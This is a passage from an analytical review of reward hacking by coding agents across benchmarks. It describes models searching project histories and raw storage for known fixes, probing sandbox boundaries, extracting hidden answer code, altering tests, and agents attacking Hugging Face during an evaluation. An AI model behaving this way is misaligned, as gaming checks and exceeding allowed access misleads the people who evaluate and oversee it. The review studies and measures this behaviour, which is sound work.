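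Models became more capable over the same period. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that the best agents can now complete about a fifth of a set of freelance jobs, up from 2.5% a year earlier. But so much else changed in that year that the timing is weak evidence of a link between capability and reward hacking.

The software used to run a model can affect its exploit rate more than the choice of model does. When the researchers replaced Muse Spark 1.3's own agent software with a general-purpose program, its average exploit rate over the nine categories that use such software rose from 41.6% to 96.6%. The model's parameters, and presumably its programming skill, did not change. GPT-6 Astra's average changed little, from 51.7% to 49.2%, though its rates in single categories moved by as much as 40 points. Any ranking of models by exploit rate therefore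 partly reflects the software that came with them.

### Why the trends disagree

Lined up by what they count, the studies contradict one another less than their headlines suggest.

| Study | What counts | Out of | As models improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | Logged exploit events, including reading the grader's private data | Task steps and chains | Little relationship |
| *ImpossibleBench* | Passing a test that contradicts the specification | Impossible tasks | More cheating overall, less in newer Claude models |
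| *EvilGenie* | Hard-coding answers or altering tests | All attempts | No overall trend over time, a fall among Anthropic's reasoning models |
| Luo and colleagues | Confirmed violations | Tasks that the models passed | A steep rise, then a fall |
| *SpecBench* | Visible score minus hidden score | No exploit rate | Smaller gaps |
| *CheatBench* | Seeking or opening a planted answer | Attempts, or tasks in the software category | Newer models cheat more outside code |

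Even if a set of models were all equally willing to exploit flaws in a task, reward hacking could appear to fall with programming skill on one benchmark and rise on another. *SpecBench* counts an honest failure to combine features towards a model's reward hacking score, so greater skill can lower the score. *ImpossibleBench* counts only successful cheating, so greater skill can raise it. In *EvilGenie*, better programmers can score lower because they leave fewer problems unsolved and so have fewer chances to cheat.

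The remaining explanation is the developers' own countermeasures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reward hacked at a higher rate than newer Claude models in three benchmarks, and *Coding or Cheating?* likewise concludes that the reward hacking users reported in early Claude models has disappeared from recent ones. Anthropic knew that its training had rewarded special-casing and had good reason to stop it. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was one of the two models that exploited least in the suite that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built, mostly from non-coding settings. This may well be because a habit that came from rewarded special-casing would show up mainly in code.

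Countermeasures would also explain why a model's developer is often a better predictor of its exploit rate than its skill is. In Desai and colleagues' very long projects, MiniMax-M2.7 was the only model that never submitted a bypass, while some of the most advanced models submitted dozens. GPT-6 Astra never exploited project histories in two separate studies, but had a 90% exploit rate on *CheatBench*'s mathematics tasks. Countermeasures would explain this difference if OpenAI had trained the model against the well-known project-history exploit, but OpenAI may have done something quite different, or the tests in those two studies may have been unusually well guarded.

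The newest models are better programmers than their predecessors and, on at least some coding tasks, exploit much less. This counts heavily against the view that skill leads to exploiting. If exploit rates rose with skill and depended on nothing else, a developer could lower them only by making its models worse at programming. The lower rates are not evidence that the newest models have lost the ability to exploit, because none of these benchmarks includes instructions to exploit.

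### Exploits of software vulnerabilities

Security researchers do ask models for exploits, but in their field the word means code that uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its owner never intended, such as revealing a password. Writing one is similar to getting past a difficult verifier, because both require reading unfamiliar code to find a case its programmers didn't consider. Since the tester requests the attack, success measures a model's ability rather than its propensity.

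A rise in this ability after training on ordinary programming alone would be good evidence for the problem-solving explanation. But test scores can't show where the ability came from. Only the developer knows whether training also included security exercises, and even general collections of code contain plenty of discussion of known flaws.

A single test can also reveal both the ability and the propensity. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes evaluations in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked models to find hidden strings, called flags, in simulated computer systems. The tasks included exploiting security flaws, and each had clear rules and an intended route to the flag. All five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried shortcuts or actions that the rules prohibited. A model that gets a flag this way has exploited the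 verifier and may not have exploited the security flaw, so counting flags can overstate the skill being tested.

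## What frontier systems do on hard tasks

Outsiders can rarely see a frontier system's training, but they can watch what it does when it gets stuck and measure how much of its apparent programming skill comes from finding existing answers instead of solving the problems.

### Searching a sandbox with no answer in it

*Coding or Cheating?* began as a search for hard training tasks for coding agents. To find them, Gui ran models on each candidate several times and looked for tasks where the reward varied a lot. In the records of these attempts, models were searching the projects' change histories for the official fix.

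To see whether models would do this with nothing to find, Gui chose ten tasks from the Linux kernel, five from the FFmpeg video tools and five from the LLVM compiler project. Gui then blocked the network and removed every later change from each project's history. Eight models (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, MiMo V2.6 Flash, and two each from the GLM, Kimi and MiniMax series) attempted each task three times. Claude Opus 4.8 served as a baseline. All the models had the same tools and instructions. They could read the code but not change it, so they had to propose a fix without testing it.

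Gui sorts the searches into three tiers, according to how far they go beyond what an engineer would normally look at:

- *Future mining* means looking through the ordinary version-control records for changes made after the task's starting point, or trying to fetch them online.
- *Hidden recovery* means reading the version-control system's raw storage, where deleted changes can survive.
- An *out-of-repository scan* means searching the rest of the machine for a newer copy of the source code or for hidden tests. This tier, which Gui rates the most severe, also includes probing the boundaries of the sandbox.

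Reading the whole history with a routine command doesn't count, even if it happens to reveal later changes. Neither does writing a fix from memory.

Nearly every model searched for an existing solution, typically after a legitimate attempt had stalled. On one Linux task, DeepSeek's model reasoned that benchmark designers usually copy a project and revert it to an earlier version, so the fix might still be there. It searched the history, the raw storage, the network and the rest of the machine, found nothing, and returned to its own plan. On an FFmpeg task, GLM-5.3 Flash remembered that the project's developers had fixed the bug and tried to download their version. When that failed, it worked out a fix from the code.

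No model searched on two of the simplest-looking tasks, correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a file-type label. More models tended to search on tasks that Gui rated harder. On the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, each MiniMax model searched on nine, whereas Kimi K2.7's only recorded search was a query about installed packages during a task about a build failure. Gui thinks such queries were probably ordinary engineering. One of the MiniMax models, M2.7, never submitted a bypass in the projects of Desai and colleagues, so searching for an answer and tampering with a verifier are evidently different behaviors.

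Gui combined each model's three runs on a task, so the results don't give a search rate per attempt, and occasional searching looks more frequent than it was. The measure of difficulty is also indirect, because it uses variation in rewards, which shows how uncertain the outcome is rather than how hard the task is. With a pass-or-fail reward, that variation is the same for a task that models solve 10% of the time as for one they solve 90% of the time. Gui's rewards had a wider range, but the limitation still applies.

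### Habit or problem-solving

Gui sees the searching as a shortcut learned from leaky training environments, "not a sign of intelligence". A learned habit would explain why different models used similar sequences of commands, and why they kept looking in a sandbox with no answer in it.

But the models lacked the information that the sandbox was clean. A stuck engineer would sensibly check whether someone had already fixed the bug, and DeepSeek's guess about how designers build benchmarks was good. The link with difficulty is also inconclusive, because problem-solvers look for help when stuck, and training on leaky tasks reinforces copying most strongly where honest attempts fail.

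Gui did not observe the training of any of the eight models. *Maco-RL* reports that its own models retrieved fixes both during training and in later evaluations, until the leaks were removed. So some real training environments rewarded this behaviour, as Gui's explanation requires, though that doesn't show that the eight models trained in such environments.

Models may learn to hunt for answers even without a leak. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of science benchmarks, conjectures that rewarding only the final answer is enough to encourage this, since a model that gives up gets no reward, while one that guesses and checks sometimes does. If this is right, training on tasks with sound verifiers could still lead a model to keep searching. The study makes no causal claim and suggests a controlled training experiment to test the idea.

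In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested how the behaviour changes with network access and the prompt. They gave three open models 300 repository tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual, three times each, with the network open or blocked. Half the conditions used a standard prompt that neither allowed nor prohibited looking up solutions. The other half added an instruction to work out the solution independently. The table gives the share of runs with at least one attempt to retrieve or reconstruct the known fix.

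| Model | Standard prompt, network open | Standard prompt, network blocked | Added instruction, network open | Added instruction, network blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 60.7% | 58.7% | 14.2% | 13.7% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 84.7% | 83.3% | 9.8% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 90.1% | 91.0% | 13.8% | 13.2% |

Blocking the network hardly changed how often the models tried to use it. On DeepSWE, a separate set of 113 tasks, GLM tried in 57% of runs and Qwen in 74% with the network blocked, and neither ever succeeded. This resembles Gui's result, but it's weaker evidence of habit than it seems because each run starts afresh. A model has to try the network to find out that it's blocked, and a single attempt is enough for the run to be counted.

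The added instruction made far more difference. Whatever the models had learned, they could mostly refrain when told to, which suggests that many of the attempts under the standard prompt came from treating a lookup as acceptable. A learned habit could also depend on the prompt, so this doesn't rule out Gui's explanation. (The judges in this study were the same three models that it tested, although people agreed with them about attempts 87.8% of the time in a sample of Qwen's runs. The judges also counted fixes written from memory, which Gui treats as honest.)

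*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that when agents couldn't download a software component, a few built a fake one outside the code they were submitting. Their submissions passed in the agents' own sandboxes but failed when the researchers ran them in clean ones. Building the fakes took some knowledge of how software projects fit together, so this is a better example of clever coding than copying a fix.

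In July 2026, about 700 agents in an OpenAI security evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answer keys, and that many of them had been given impossible tasks by mistake. A single memorized trick can hardly explain why agents worked together to investigate a scorer, though training could still have made them willing to cheat.

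### The baseline model in another setting

Gui recorded no searches by Claude Opus 4.8 except package queries on the build-failure task. A capable coding model can therefore work on hard tasks without searching for the answer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that searching follows automatically from skill. But Gui doesn't report how many tasks each model solved. Opus may have had less reason to search because it could solve more of them, in which case its skill would have reduced its reward hacking.

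The same model, Opus 4.8, behaved very differently in a study by Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) describes an automated audit of 731 attempts by the model, at its maximum reasoning setting, on the repository tasks of SWE-bench Pro. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved the fix rather than derived it. The model found the fix online in 57% of all attempts and took it from the project's history in 9%.

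In Jain's standard setup, both the web and the history were available, so retrieval worked. That can't fully explain why the two studies' results differ, because Gui also counted failed attempts and found none by Opus to reach the network. The tasks and instructions also differed. Gui asked for a plan, and Jain notes that models tried to hack more often when told to keep working without stopping. Neither study isolates the cause, but Jain's audit contradicts Gui's conclusion that recent Claude models have stopped the reward hacking that users reported in earlier ones.

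Opus 4.6, an older Claude model, was also inconsistent across benchmarks. Its score barely changed when Jain's team removed access to known fixes. But MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes METR's finding that the model tried to reward hack in about 80% of attempts on an early version of MirrorCode, another benchmark.

Opus 4.8 could solve most of the tasks for which it retrieved a fix without doing so. When Jain's team sealed the project history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Before the restrictions, it had used retrieved fixes to pass about 55% of all tasks, or 63% of the tasks it passed. If the restrictions affected only those tasks, the model could still solve roughly three quarters of them by itself. Dan and colleagues report something similar for an unnamed frontier model, which copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks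 that it passed. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of them (68%).

These models often looked up answers they could have worked out, which suggests a habit or a preference for the quicker route more than a last resort. So a high rate of looking up answers doesn't imply an equally large gap in programming skill.

### A score that jumped over a weekend

Developers can avoid the problems of comparing different models by following a single model through training. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes the reinforcement learning of Laguna M.1, a model from the AI developer Poolside. Over one weekend, the model's score on SWE-bench Pro rose by 20% to about 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard, above much larger models. No other benchmark showed the same jump.

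The cause was leaked history in the benchmark's task files, which still contained changes made after the starting point. The model had begun to look there for the reference solution. Its exploit rate had evidently risen without a comparable improvement in general programming skill, since an improvement of that size should have shown up elsewhere.

It is unclear from the account whether the tasks used for training had the same leak. If they did, the model had probably earned reward for looking in the history. Otherwise, reinforcement learning may have made the model more exploratory in general, as Adams and colleagues suggest happens, and it then came across the leak in the benchmark. The second possibility would support the idea that legitimate training can lead to exploits.

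After the team removed the leaked history, the model tried to copy the project from GitHub. When they blocked GitHub, it turned to web archives, other code-hosting sites and package registries. Telling the model not to copy solutions measurably reduced the hacking but didn't end it.

Some of these searches were hard to classify. On a graphics task, an agent found a small published program for a similar problem and drew on it without copying it directly. Adams and colleagues point out that relating a new problem to one somebody has already solved is an important part of software engineering. The problem-solving reading is most plausible here, because a model that gets better at finding relevant earlier work will probably also get better at finding the answer key.

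### How exploits distort measurements of skill

Researchers who study whether more skilled models exploit more usually measure programming skill by the share of tasks a model passes. That share includes passes gained through exploits, so a model that exploits more can look like a better programmer.

METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR was measuring the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It defines cheating as any attempt to do better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task prohibits. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

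| Treatment of cheating | Sol's time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three describe the same model on the same tasks. METR considers none of them robust. Leaving the cheating out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and 270 hours is far beyond what the test suite can measure reliably. From other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, METR judges that Sol's skill is not significantly beyond that of other leading models. If that's right, unusually heavy cheating did not come with unusual skill. (OpenAI supplied some of those scores and had to approve the post before publication, though METR says that the review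 did not change its conclusions.)

Models other than Sol also cheat. According to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, METR found cheating in 16% of successful runs on its hardest tasks.

None of METR's treatments gives the number we want, which is how often the model would succeed if it couldn't cheat. Let $k$ be the share of tasks that a model can solve honestly, $e$ the share that it passes by cheating, and $u$ the fraction of those cheated passes that it could have earned honestly. Then

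$$\text{score with cheating as success}=k+(1-u)\,e$$

$$\text{score with cheating as failure}=k-u\,e$$

Jain's figures for Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro give $k$ = 73%, $e$ ≈ 55% and $u$ ≈ 0.74. Counting retrieved fixes as successes gives 87%, and counting them as failures gives 32%. The second figure is much further from the sealed score, because the model could have solved most of the tasks on which it cheated. Excluding all the tasks on which it cheated gives about 71%, which happens to be close to the sealed score for this model but may not be for others.

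The choice of scoring can create a relationship between skill and cheating where none exists. Suppose $k$ and $e$ are unrelated across many models and vary by the same amount, and $u$ is 0.74 for all of them. The correlation between the measured score and the cheating rate is then

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{1+a^2}}$$

where $a=1-u$ if cheating counts as success and $a=-u$ if it counts as failure. The correlation comes out at about +0.25 with the first method and about −0.6 with the second. Two researchers could study the same models and reach opposite conclusions about whether better programmers cheat more.

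A better comparison measures models' skill when they cannot access the known answers. Jain's team did this for SWE-bench Multilingual and compared the results with each model's score in the ordinary setup.

| Model and reasoning setting | Sealed score | Gain with ordinary access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum | 82.0% | 9.1 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7, maximum | 80.5% | 4.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum | 76.1% | 0.3 points |
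| GPT-5.4, extra high | 75.2% | 3.8 points |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 74.4% | 3.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8, low | 74.4% | 5.2 points |
| Composer 2.5 | 71.6% | 7.5 points |

At the maximum setting, Opus 4.8 scored 14.8 points higher than Opus 4.6 in the ordinary setup but 6.0 points higher with the answers sealed off, so about 60% of its apparent improvement disappeared. Across the three Opus models at that setting, those that scored higher with the answers sealed off also gained more from ordinary access, which supports Jain's conclusion that newer and more sophisticated models hack more.

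The other rows fit less well. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, had the lowest sealed score in the table and the second-largest gain. At its low setting, Opus 4.8 scored below Opus 4.6 when sealed but gained far more from ordinary access. The gain is also an imperfect measure of cheating, because it misses retrieval on tasks the model could have solved anyway and some of it may come from legitimate uses of the internet.

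Weak tests can inflate scores even without deliberate cheating. Across 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, Rajan found that pass rates were 14.1 percentage points higher on tasks whose tests were known to accept a wrong patch than on other tasks that people rated equally difficult. Some of this difference may come from wrong patches that passed, but tasks with weak tests may also be easier in ways that the human ratings missed.

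Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of 642 tasks on the revised SWE-Bench Pro, the highest score among 11 systems. The network was blocked and grading took place in a clean sandbox, so the model couldn't look up fixes online, though it could still have remembered public ones. When Dan and colleagues left the network open, Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 5.0% of runs, whereas the older Opus 4.8 had found the fix online in 57% of attempts on the original benchmark. The tasks and prompts were not identical, but Opus 5 searched less here, perhaps partly because it could solve nearly every task without searching.
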